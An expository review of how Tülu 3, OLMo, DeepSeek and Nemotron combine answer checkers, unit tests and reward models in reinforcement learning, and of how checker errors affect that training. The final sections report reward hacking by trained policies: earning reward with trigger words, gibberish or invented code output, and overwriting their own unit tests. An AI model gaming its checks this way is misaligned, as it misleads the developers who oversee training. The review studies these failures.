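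The factor $\lambda$ reduces the weight of distant changes. A prediction error at the final token has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier. In a solution of a few hundred tokens, the training signal for the early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from changes in the value model's predictions. If those predictions are poor, even a perfect checker can't fully compensate.

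Lambert and colleagues compared starting the value model from the UltraFeedback reward model with starting it from the DPO-trained policy, again with six KL coefficients. Both could improve on the DPO model, but starting from the reward model gave the highest GSM8K score and higher average scores. They conclude that the value model is important in RLVR. A plausible reason is that a reward model, unlike a policy that has only learned to predict text, has already learned to turn a text into a single score.

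So a reward model helped with math even though it never scored an answer directly. It had been trained on general preferences, which suggests that math pairs aren't necessary for this benefit. More math pairs might give the value model a better starting point, but the team didn't vary the share of math and code pairs. The value model also keeps learning from the checker's rewards during training, so whatever it gained from comparison pairs may matter mostly in the early steps.

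For the final 8B run, the team started the value model from a different reward model, trained on the full 8B preference mixture. That mixture probably included the roughly 29,000 math and code pairs estimated above. The release also lists this reward model for the 70B and 405B models. The team trained the 405B policy with an 8-billion-parameter value model to save computation.

### What each stage added

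The table shows scores after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, in that order. At 8B, RLVR raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6, MATH from 42.0 to 43.7 and the average over all benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.8. At 70B, GSM8K stayed at 93.5 and the average rose from 75.9 to 76.0. AlpacaEval 2 compares chat answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The team didn't look at results on DeepMind Mathematics while developing the models.

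| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 → 33.0 → 35.4 | 49.7 → 49.4 → 49.8 | not reported |
| HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
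| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |

At both 8B and 70B, DPO on the comparison pairs improved math scores more than the new checker stage, RLVR. DPO raised the 8B model's MATH score by 10.5 points, and RLVR added another 1.7. We can't attribute the DPO gain to the math pairs in the mixture, because the team never ran DPO without them.

On DeepMind Mathematics, by contrast, DPO raised the 8B score by only 0.7 points and RLVR raised it by 2.4. Lambert and colleagues think formatting explains much of the mismatch. Their models had learned to write in LaTeX, which suits MATH but interfered with both reasoning and answer extraction on DeepMind Mathematics. So formatting may account for some of DPO's apparent gain on MATH, or it may have hidden a real gain elsewhere.

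At 405B, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and RLVR then raised it by 7.4. The team used only MATH prompts for RLVR, since the model had nearly saturated GSM8K and the instruction prompts hadn't helped much. They ran out of compute after 75 steps, while the MATH score was still improving.

The changes in the overall average are small. Five supervised fine-tuning runs at 8B that differed only in their random seed had averages from 59.8 to 60.1, a range almost as large as the 0.4-point gain from RLVR. The team chose the final 8B checkpoint for its results on MATH and IFEval, which would tend to raise those two scores. Some other 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K, but they usually did worse on other benchmarks.

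Checkers also worked better after preference training on comparison pairs, which is the order this recipe used. Starting RLVR from the supervised model reached the same training reward as starting from the DPO model, but the policy had to move further from its starting point, and stronger starting models usually did better on the test set.

### OLMo 2 and the switch to GRPO

Ai2 reused the recipe for OLMo 2, a family of models it pretrained itself. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the developers again used GPT-4o to rate answers, this time from 20 models with permissive licenses. Their list of preference data includes the persona instruction pairs but no persona math or code sets. It also includes 117,025 prompts reused from fine-tuning, a type of source that included math in Tülu 3. The developers left code out of the evaluation because it wasn't a target for these models.

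For the 7B and 13B models, PPO's value models started as copies of reward models trained on the preference data. The 13B model first went through RLVR on mixed prompts. Its math scores were then lower than those of an earlier development model, so it went through two more runs, first on GSM8K and then on MATH. Each run started with a fresh copy of the reward model as its value model.

The 1B and 32B models were trained with GRPO instead, which has no value model and so needs no reward model to initialize one. The scores below were again measured after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR.

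| Model | RLVR algorithm | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | GRPO | 52.1 → 59.0 → 68.3 | 13.2 → 14.1 → 20.7 | 36.9 → 40.6 → 42.7 |
| 7B | PPO | 74.6 → 82.6 → 85.1 | 25.3 → 30.3 → 32.5 | 51.4 → 55.9 → 56.5 |
| 13B | PPO | 76.3 → 82.3 → 87.4 | 29.5 → 35.2 → 39.2 | 56.6 → 62.0 → 63.4 |
| 32B | GRPO | 78.4 → 85.7 → 87.6 | 35.9 → 46.8 → 49.7 | 61.7 → 68.8 → 68.8 |

The models trained with GRPO improved on math about as much as those trained with PPO, so doing without a value model doesn't seem to have hurt much. But the developers don't report training any one model size with both methods, and the GRPO models are the smallest and the largest. Tülu 3 found that PPO worked better when its value model started from a reward model than from another starting point. That comparison doesn't show whether PPO would beat GRPO.

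GRPO also needs less memory and computation than PPO because it has no value model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* estimates that dropping a value model as large as the policy roughly halves both during training. The saving would be much smaller for a model like Tülu 3 405B, whose value model was tiny compared with the policy. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, a November 2026 paper about Ai2's training library, still considers PPO, which uses a value model, alongside GRPO.

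Where developers do switch to GRPO, the reward model loses its last direct influence on math training with a checker.

### Olmo 3 brings back the persona prompts

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later model family that includes Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Their DPO data has 200,000 prompts, including 19,370 for math and 23,384 for code. These include 18,269 persona math and Python prompts from Tülu 3, a kind that the earlier team left out of its preference data.

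The pairs are new, however. The developers took every chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, instead of asking a judge to rate answers. They call this delta learning because it relies on the difference in quality between the two answers. On a stricter version of HumanEval, the large model scores 90.9% and the small one 14.8%. For problems of that difficulty, about 77% of the pairs would have a right chosen answer and a wrong rejected one if the two results were independent. The method therefore produces many correctness pairs without running a checker.

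Training on the pairs with DPO worked better than further fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. DPO raised a 7B model's average from 70.3 to 72.9, while fine-tuning lowered it to 64.5. The developers also tested DPO and RLVR separately and together, with the results below. AIME is a difficult high school math competition, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Training of the 7B model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
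|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| With DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| With RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| With DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO and RLVR together gave the best average, so the pairs were still useful when checkers were available. On LiveCodeBench, DPO alone did better than RLVR alone, even though RLVR now included unit tests. These results come from single runs, with 1,000 steps of RLVR. They are good evidence for DPO pairs in general, but the pairs covered chat, science and safety as well as math and code, and the developers didn't measure the contribution of the math and code pairs separately. A reward model might also learn less from such pairs than a policy does, because it could learn to recognize the larger Qwen model's writing instead.

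With longer training, checkers improved results much more than the small RLVR gains in the original Tülu 3 runs suggest. The 32B Instruct model in the Olmo 3.1 update, which answers without long reasoning, scored 8.2% on AIME 2025 after supervised fine-tuning, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after reinforcement learning.

Olmo 3 uses a modified form of GRPO for reinforcement learning. The Think models are trained on about 105,000 prompts, and checkers score the answers to math, code and instruction-following prompts. For chat prompts, a general Qwen model takes the place of a reward model trained on comparison pairs. It gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and sees a reference answer when there is one. Olmo 3 also leaves out the step in GRPO that divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four chat answers score 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, the first gets an advantage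 of 0.0075 instead of 1.73.

The judge maintained the quality of chat answers, which the checkers couldn't do. When the developers trained only on checkable instructions, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores, meaning that the policy followed constraints better but wrote worse chat answers. Training on all four kinds of prompt gave a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high.

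## Sending some prompts to checkers and the rest to a reward model

Olmo 3 scores math and code answers with checkers and chat answers with a language model's judgment. Several large developers now divide their training prompts in a similar way. An equation with a known solution goes to an answer matcher, a programming task goes to its unit tests, and a request for advice about a job offer goes to a reward model. Because each prompt has only one source of reward, developers don't have to decide how to weigh style against correctness.

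The division also determines which answers the reward model ever scores in training, and so what it could gain from math and code pairs.

### One mixed batch

Suppose a batch contains three prompts and the policy writes four answers to each.

| Prompt | Source of reward | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve an equation | Answer matcher | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Write a function | Unit tests | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
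| Advise on a job offer | Reward model | 7.2, 6.8, 6.4, 6.0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

The raw rewards aren't comparable, since even the worst advice gets six times the reward of a correct solution. But in group-relative training, subtracting the group's mean removes the difference in level, and dividing by its standard deviation removes the difference in spread. Multiplying all the reward model's scores by ten would leave the advantages unchanged.

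Without the division by the standard deviation, the scale of the scores matters. The advice prompt would have advantages between −0.6 and +0.6, close to the ±0.5 for the equation prompt. If the advice scores were ten times larger, the advantages would run from −6 to +6 and the advice prompt would dominate the update. Olmo 3 leaves out this division, but its judge's scores stay between 0 and 1.

Penalties also need a suitable scale. When an answer to an English prompt contains another language, *Nemotron-Cascade* penalizes it with a score 10 below the lowest in the batch, because the reward model's scores have no fixed limits. If the last piece of advice in the example got −4 for mixing languages, its advantage would be −1.73 and the other three would get +0.66, +0.58 and +0.49, so the penalty would work but nearly erase the differences between the acceptable answers.

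Normalizing the rewards doesn't fix the balance between subjects, because uniform groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, still carry no signal. If the policy solves each math problem 95% of the time and writes 16 answers, about 44% of the math groups are uniform. In a batch that is half math and half chat, chat would then supply about 64% of the useful groups. Developers can limit this shift toward chat by choosing harder problems. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) removed prompts that the model already answered correctly every time after supervised fine-tuning.

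### DeepSeek-R1's reward model had no reasoning pairs

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe an influential early version of this design in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The team at DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, on reasoning problems alone. Rules checked the final answer and the format, and test cases checked programs. The team avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computation.

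DeepSeek-R1 was also meant to write well and answer everyday questions. In its last stage of reinforcement learning, rules still scored answers to math, code and logic prompts, while two reward models scored answers to general prompts, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

The team trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs, all on non-reasoning questions. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomized, and the team kept only pairs with a clear average difference between the two answers. They also kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall. They trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe.

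This stage lasted 1,700 steps, but the team used the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking. Over the whole stage, AlpacaEval 2 rose from 62.1 to 87.6, AIME 2024 from 78.1 to 79.8 and LiveCodeBench from 64.6 to 65.9. A policy can therefore improve a lot at chat and keep its math and code skills with a reward model trained on no reasoning pairs.

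The score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to difficult user requests, also rose, from 75.6 to 92.3. But the DeepSeek judge that labeled the pairs had used Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so the reward model may have learned to prefer the kind of answer that scores well on that benchmark. Guo and colleagues also don't compare this reward model with one also trained on math and code pairs, which might have done better.

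### Nemotron-Cascade uses one reward at a time

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* uses different rewards at different stages of training, so math answers and chat answers never share a batch. The policy first trains with a reward model on general prompts, then goes through separate stages for instruction following, math, competitive programming and software engineering.

Unlike DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness model, this reward model was trained on technical pairs. It started from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and about 36,000 of its 82,000 pairs came from HelpSteer3, which includes science and code. The developers also made pairs in which the rejected answer was a stronger model's response to a slightly different question. These answers were fluent but off-topic, and harder to spot than clumsy ones.

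The developers removed math and competitive programming prompts from the reward model's stage because they trusted checkers more, although the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 98.4% on RewardBench's reasoning category. In early experiments, which may have used a different version of the reward model, leaving the math prompts in had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

Training with the reward model still improved math and code. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter thinking model before and after this stage.

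| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 71.7 | 89.9 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 |

The developers attribute this to the policy becoming less wordy and repetitive, so that more of its solutions fit within the length limit. A reward model can apparently help with math by discouraging rambling in general, without having to recognize a correct solution. The science and code pairs may have contributed, but the developers don't report a reward model trained without them.

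*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) changes the order and puts instruction following first, because training on it had damaged the quality of chat answers and a later stage with a reward model could repair that. The new reward model is a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the HelpSteer3 method to write critiques. It compares every pair among the policy's 16 answers, or 120 pairs per prompt. The developers add a KL penalty in the reward-model stage to protect other abilities, but not in the instruction-following stage.

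The prompts come from three sources: HelpSteer3, a dataset of votes by chatbot users, and a safety dataset. The stated aims include solving coding and math problems that no checker can grade, so the reward model appears to score some technical answers.

### From mixed batches to specialist teachers

NVIDIA's main Nemotron 3 series instead mixed many tasks in each batch. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) did this for the first time, though it kept a separate stage for human preferences afterward. *Nemotron 3 Super* mixed 21 kinds of task, including math, code, safety and chat, and found that training on one kind at a time severely hurt results on other benchmarks.

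*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a problem with mixing tasks, which is that each task gets a smaller share of the batch as developers add more. The batch size was 8,192, with 16 answers per prompt. If 8,192 counts answers, a batch has 512 prompts, or an average of about 34 for each of the roughly 15 areas the developers list. Because of these shrinking shares, the developers trained more than ten specialist models after the mixed stage and used them as teachers for a single student.

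The student learns through on-policy distillation. It writes an answer, and the teacher for that subject calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the advantage of a token $y_t$ after the text $c_t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. All teachers provide this same kind of signal, whether they learned from unit tests or from a reward model, so the difference in reward scales disappears at this stage.

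Nemotron 3.5 Super combines the two approaches. It first goes through a joint stage, where either a checker or a reward model scores each answer, depending on the task. Separate teachers for reasoning and chat then start from the resulting model. The reasoning teacher trains on science, math and competitive programming. Tests score its programs, and a language model verifies its math and science answers. The chat teacher learns mainly from a generative reward model, which compares each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer by Google's Gemma 4. In the first round of distillation, 25% of prompts go to the reasoning teacher and 20% to the chat teacher.

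DeepSeek made a similar change. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the mixed stage of reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialist models. Rules and test cases still provide the reward for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy scores answers against rubrics, or lists of what a good answer should contain, and DeepSeek no longer trains a reward model that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning improves how well the policy scores answers as well as how well it writes them.

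A judge of this kind can use the math it learned from checkers. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the judge needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. Developers who use one have less reason to collect math pairs just to teach a separate reward model to recognize correct solutions.

The recipes differ most in what the preference judge learned from.

| Recipe | Training of the preference judge | Math or code included? |
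|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66,000 helpfulness pairs; 106,000 safety prompts | No reasoning questions in the helpfulness pairs |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 82,000 pairs | Yes, through HelpSteer3 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | HelpSteer3 method | HelpSteer3 covers science, math and code |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rubric-guided tasks and a few human annotations | The judge is the policy, which also learns math and code |

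### Chat prompts that contain math or code

When checkers score every math and code prompt, comparison pairs on those subjects can help only by improving how the reward model scores other prompts. The evidence that they do is encouraging but limited, and DeepSeek-R1 did well without relying on this kind of transfer.

But real requests don't divide neatly by subject. Suppose someone has 5,000 dollars in savings earning 4% a year and a 5,000-dollar debt at 18%, and asks whether to pay off the debt. Doing so saves 900 dollars in interest and gives up 200, for a net gain of 700 over a year. One answer explains this briefly. Another is warmer and better organized, but adds the two amounts instead of subtracting and gives the gain as 1,100 dollars. The request has no reference answer, so a reward model scores both. If it can't detect the error, it may well score the second answer higher, and training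 will then make such mistakes more likely.

The same is true of code reviews and explanations of proofs. Unit tests can show whether a program works, but not whether a reviewer found the real bug or invented one. An explanation can reach a true conclusion and still leave out a necessary case. For these prompts, the reward model needs some skill in math or code, even if checkers score every competition problem.

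This is the strongest argument for keeping math and code pairs when prompts are split between checkers and a reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data could make the policy's training unstable or cause it to collapse, so the policy's prompts were taken from the reward model's training set. By the same reasoning, a reward model that will score questions about loans should be trained on questions about loans, and some of the more attractive answers should contain a wrong calculation. The argument is weaker for pairs of solutions to competition problems, because prompts like those go to the checker.

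It is harder to tell how much these mixed prompts matter. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses Arena-Hard to measure progress on technical problems that have no checker. In one run, 160 training steps with the reward model raised the score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 71.5 to 80.7. A language model judges the answers, so the gain could reflect clearer writing as well as fewer mistakes. The score also doesn't separate requests that contain math or code from the rest.

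The first Nemotron-Cascade removed everything related to math from the reward model's stage, which could exclude requests to explain a proof. If the later math stage accepts only problems with reference answers, nothing would reward good explanations. Sending every prompt without a usable checker to the reward model avoids this gap, but the reward model then has to be good enough at judging math and code.

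Software tasks can lack a working checker. Many of the bug-fixing problems in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* had no environment for running the code, so *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used GPT-OSS-120B, a general language model, to score the repairs. The policy's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, rose from 41.9% to 44.3% with a simple repair procedure and from 49.8% to 50.8% when it worked as an agent. So a language model's scores can be useful for code, possibly without a reward model trained on code pairs.

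### Dividing the requirements of one instruction

A prompt with both checkable and uncheckable parts can be divided between a checker and the reward model. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides the requirements within a single instruction. Its experiments concern instruction following, and none divides a math or code problem this way.

Suppose a prompt asks for an enthusiastic description of a hotel that mentions breakfast and is under 100 words. A short program checks the length and the keyword, and a language model, QwQ-32B, reasons about the tone. Peng and colleagues call the first two requirements hard constraints and the third a soft constraint. The program returns 1 if the answer meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise, and the language model does the same for the soft ones. The reward is the average of the two scores, so an enthusiastic description of 120 words gets 0.5.

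Peng and colleagues built about 22,000 such instructions, averaging 6.2 constraints each, and used GRPO to train the supervised Tülu 3 8B model on them. They repeated the training with parts of the reward removed or replaced. Multi-IF extends IFEval's checkable instructions over several turns, and CFBench covers a wider range of constraints.

| Reward during training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
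|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Code checks alone did worst and lowered the CFBench score below that of the starting model, presumably because the policy learned to ignore requirements that earned no reward. About 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so this reward covered only a small part of the instructions.

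Using the language model for everything lowered scores by only 2 to 3 points compared with the full method, even though QwQ is bad at counting words and checking keywords. In a pilot test with pairs of answers that differed only in hard constraints, it identified the better answer 31.5% of the time, while code did so 60.6% of the time. Leaving the hard constraints unchecked gave a slightly higher score than the full method on CFBench, 73.0 against 72.0.

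The choice of language model made a larger difference on IFEval, where replacing QwQ with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't produce long reasoning, lowered the score by 7.6 points. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because the judge has to assess all the soft constraints at once, which is hard without working through them. If the same holds for math explanations, a precise check of the final number won't make up for a poor judge of the reasoning.

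A similar division could work for the question about savings and debt. A program would check that the answer gives 700 dollars, and a model would judge the advice. But someone has to calculate and confirm the 700 dollars before training, whereas a length limit is already stated in the prompt. Developers could work out and confirm the answers to prompts they write themselves, but it would be much harder for a large collection of real user questions.

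QwQ was also slow, taking about 80% of the time in each training step. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter replacement on about 130,000 of QwQ's judgments. The policy trained with this replacement scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 with QwQ and 77.1 with the same small model before that training. Each of the replacement's training examples was a single answer with a verdict on whether it met the constraints, so even the specialized judge didn't need comparison pairs.

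## Where answer checkers and unit tests go wrong

If checkers score all the math and code answers in training, the case for dropping math and code comparison pairs depends on how good the checkers are. Checkers make mistakes, some of which developers can fix by improving the checker. Even a correct verdict leaves out much of what makes an answer good, such as a clear explanation.

### Recall and false positives

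In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of judging math answers before introducing HERO, a training method that combines a checker with a reward model. They chose 250 problems whose answers are hard to check and had three language models answer each one. Their percentages imply that 386 of the 750 answers were right and 364 were wrong.

A checker can have high precision and still reject most right answers. The math_reward checker from verl, a training library, accepted 39 of the 386 right answers, a recall of 10.1%. It accepted one of the 364 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 0.3%. This means 39 of the 40 answers it accepted were right, a precision of 97.5%.

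| Judge | Right answers accepted | Recall | Wrong answers accepted | False positive rate | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward (verl) | 39 | 10.1% | 1 | 0.3% | 9.8 |
| math_verify (verl) | 264 | 68.4% | 0 | 0.0% | 68.4 |
| Math-Verify library | 149 | 38.6% | 6 | 1.6% | 37.0 |
| general-verifier, a language model | 191 | 49.5% | 23 | 6.3% | 43.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 354 | 91.7% | 169 | 46.4% | 45.3 |
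| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 325 | 84.2% | 122 | 33.5% | 50.7 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 285 | 73.8% | 87 | 23.9% | 49.9 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 241 | 62.4% | 66 | 18.1% | 44.3 |

AceMath-7B-RM, a math reward model, scores an answer instead of marking it right or wrong, so Tao and colleagues accepted an answer if its score reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 1 to 7 removed 103 false positives, but the model also rejected 113 more right answers. At a threshold of 5, it accepted 21 more right answers than verl's math_verify, but it also accepted 87 wrong answers, while math_verify accepted no wrong answers.

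The reward model had a harder job because it judged each solution without seeing the reference answer. According to Tao and colleagues, most math reward models learn from problems with checkable answers. The high recall suggests that this training carries over to answers that a rule-based checker can't match to the reference. But using a single threshold for all problems may understate how well the reward model would do in group-relative training, which only compares answers to the same problem.

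The rates also depend heavily on the test set. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test in which the same reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers were artificially corrupted solutions.

### Why answer matchers reject right answers

Rule-based checkers do better on more typical training problems. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three of them on four math datasets used for reinforcement learning (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025, first titled *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*). More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of the right answers. They accepted only 78% of the right answers on Skywork-OR1, one of the more challenging datasets, and less than 60% on general science questions.

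Recall was also lower for answers from stronger models, because those models solve complex problems whose answers the rules handle badly. For example, a checker may mark "180 minutes" wrong when the reference answer is "3 hours". So a checker that works well at the start of a project may become less reliable as the policies improve.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined about 226,000 answers that a common rule-based checker had rejected, and two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right. That figure is a share of rejected answers, whereas a false negative rate is a share of all right answers. For example, if 80 of 100 answers are right and a checker rejects 12 of those and all 20 wrong ones, 37.5% of its rejections are mistakes, but it has rejected only 15% of the right answers.

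Answer checkers most often made errors because the answer or the reference contained ordinary language. The next most common cause was differences in formatting and notation, such as when one used an interval and the other an inequality.

Many mistaken rejections of correct answers should be easy to fix. *Where the Verifier Fails* rewrote known answers without changing their meaning and ran four checker configurations on them, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. With the Math-Verify library's default LaTeX settings, 93% of the mistaken rejections came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a period after the answer. Policies don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages aren't error rates for actual training.

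One configuration also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it marked 10,001 as correct when the reference was 10,000.

### What wrong verdicts do to training

False negatives can remove the training signal from a whole group of answers. If two of eight answers are right and the checker rejects both, all eight get the same reward. If the checker accepts only one of the two, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 and the other right answer −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. The policy then learns the format the checker accepts along with the math.

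Xu and colleagues found that answer checkers often reject right answers. Early in training, the checker found no right answer in 50% of answer groups, while language models that regraded the answers found none in only 35%.

If errors were random, they would mostly slow training down. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors shrink the average signal by a factor of

$$J = \text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}$$

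which is the last column of the table divided by 100. By this measure, verl's math_reward would leave about a tenth of the signal, AceMath-7B-RM at most half, and math_verify about two thirds. But real errors follow patterns, and a policy can learn those patterns.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) deliberately added errors to a checker for arithmetic problems and trained two small models with it. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at arithmetic. So even a very high false negative rate only delayed learning, because the policy could find another way to write its answers. If the checker rejects everything in some area of math, changing how answers are written doesn't help, and the policy learns nothing there.

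Planted false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy started its answers with that word but mostly kept reasoning correctly. When the trigger word was "python", the policy wrote Python-like code followed by made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker. The outcome depended on how common the trigger was before training and on whether answers containing it tended to be right.

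Language models used as checkers can have similar triggers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to check answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which raised its recall on them from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training steps, a policy trained with this checker began earning rewards for a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or for long stretches of gibberish. The checker's improved test scores had not revealed this weakness. Another checker, which outputs a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, resisted such tricks in both tests and training.

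An ordinary reward model doesn't write out reasoning either, but that doesn't make it safe. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a process reward model scored whole answers, and the policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Replacing a strict checker with a reward model could therefore replace false negatives, which mostly slow learning, with false positives that make the policy much less accurate.

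*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that what developers observe during RLVR generally isn't enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. The reward can rise because the model gives more right answers or because the checker accepts more wrong ones. The paper recommends auditing some answers separately for correctness, and in its experiments a correction based on partial audits reduced the accepted errors.

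### Programs that pass weak tests

Unit tests more often accept wrong programs, because a few tests can't cover every input. Suppose a function should return true only for prime numbers, and the tests check it on 2, 7 and 8. A function that returns true for 2 and every odd number passes all three tests, but it also returns true for 9, which isn't prime.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how often programs that pass a task's unit tests fail additional ones. The programs were written for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. MBPP-Plus adds about 105 tests per task. Among programs by a small Qwen model that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones.

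Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because the extra tests have errors too. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that earned a reward during training but failed the extra tests, and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of problems with the tests, such as inputs the task didn't allow.

Tests for larger tasks can also accept wrong code. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which an automated search found, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a wrong repair that passed the tests. This figure counts tasks where the search found at least one such repair, so the share of wrong repairs that pass could be much lower.

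Competition problems usually have more thorough tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) builds a large collection of these tests and measures their quality with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. Even so, *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found about 6,000 submissions for which the tests' verdict disagreed with the true label.

Adding tests can create false negatives. In one example from *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests reduced the share of wrong programs that passed from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also reduced the share of correct programs that passed from 100% to 80.52%. With equal numbers of correct and wrong programs, the extra tests would newly reject more correct programs than wrong ones. For another problem, the new inputs were so demanding that most correct programs timed out.

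Weak tests don't always hurt the policy much. Zhang trained the small Qwen model on the same 250 tasks with the original tests and with the extra ones, using five random seeds for each. The original tests gave rewards 8.37 points higher, but the resulting policy was only 0.20 points worse on new tasks. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, and they didn't become more common during training. The runs lasted 400 steps and used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so stronger policies or longer runs might be affected more.

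The damage is greater when a policy finds a general way to pass tests without solving the tasks. It might store the expected outputs of known tests, make the program stop before a test can fail, or change the testing code. If one of 16 attempts succeeds this way, training makes similar attempts more likely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy could overwrite its own tests. Eventually 99.9% of its attempts exploited this, and only 1.2% of its programs worked. More tests wouldn't have helped, because the policy could overwrite those as well.

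These errors carry over into correctness pairs, which may be why Zhu and colleagues got a less useful reward model from pairs labeled with machine-written tests. Code pairs can therefore make up for weak tests only if their labels come from a more reliable source, such as stronger tests or careful human review.

### What a correct verdict leaves out

An answer matcher accepts invalid methods that happen to give the right number, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Two programs can pass the same unit tests even if one has clear names and a simple structure and the other is almost impossible to maintain.

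Scores based only on final answers can differ from scores that also require valid reasoning, as Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In some of the work they review, RLVR produced larger gains when the score also required valid reasoning, so a difference between the two scores doesn't mean that training on final answers makes the reasoning worse.

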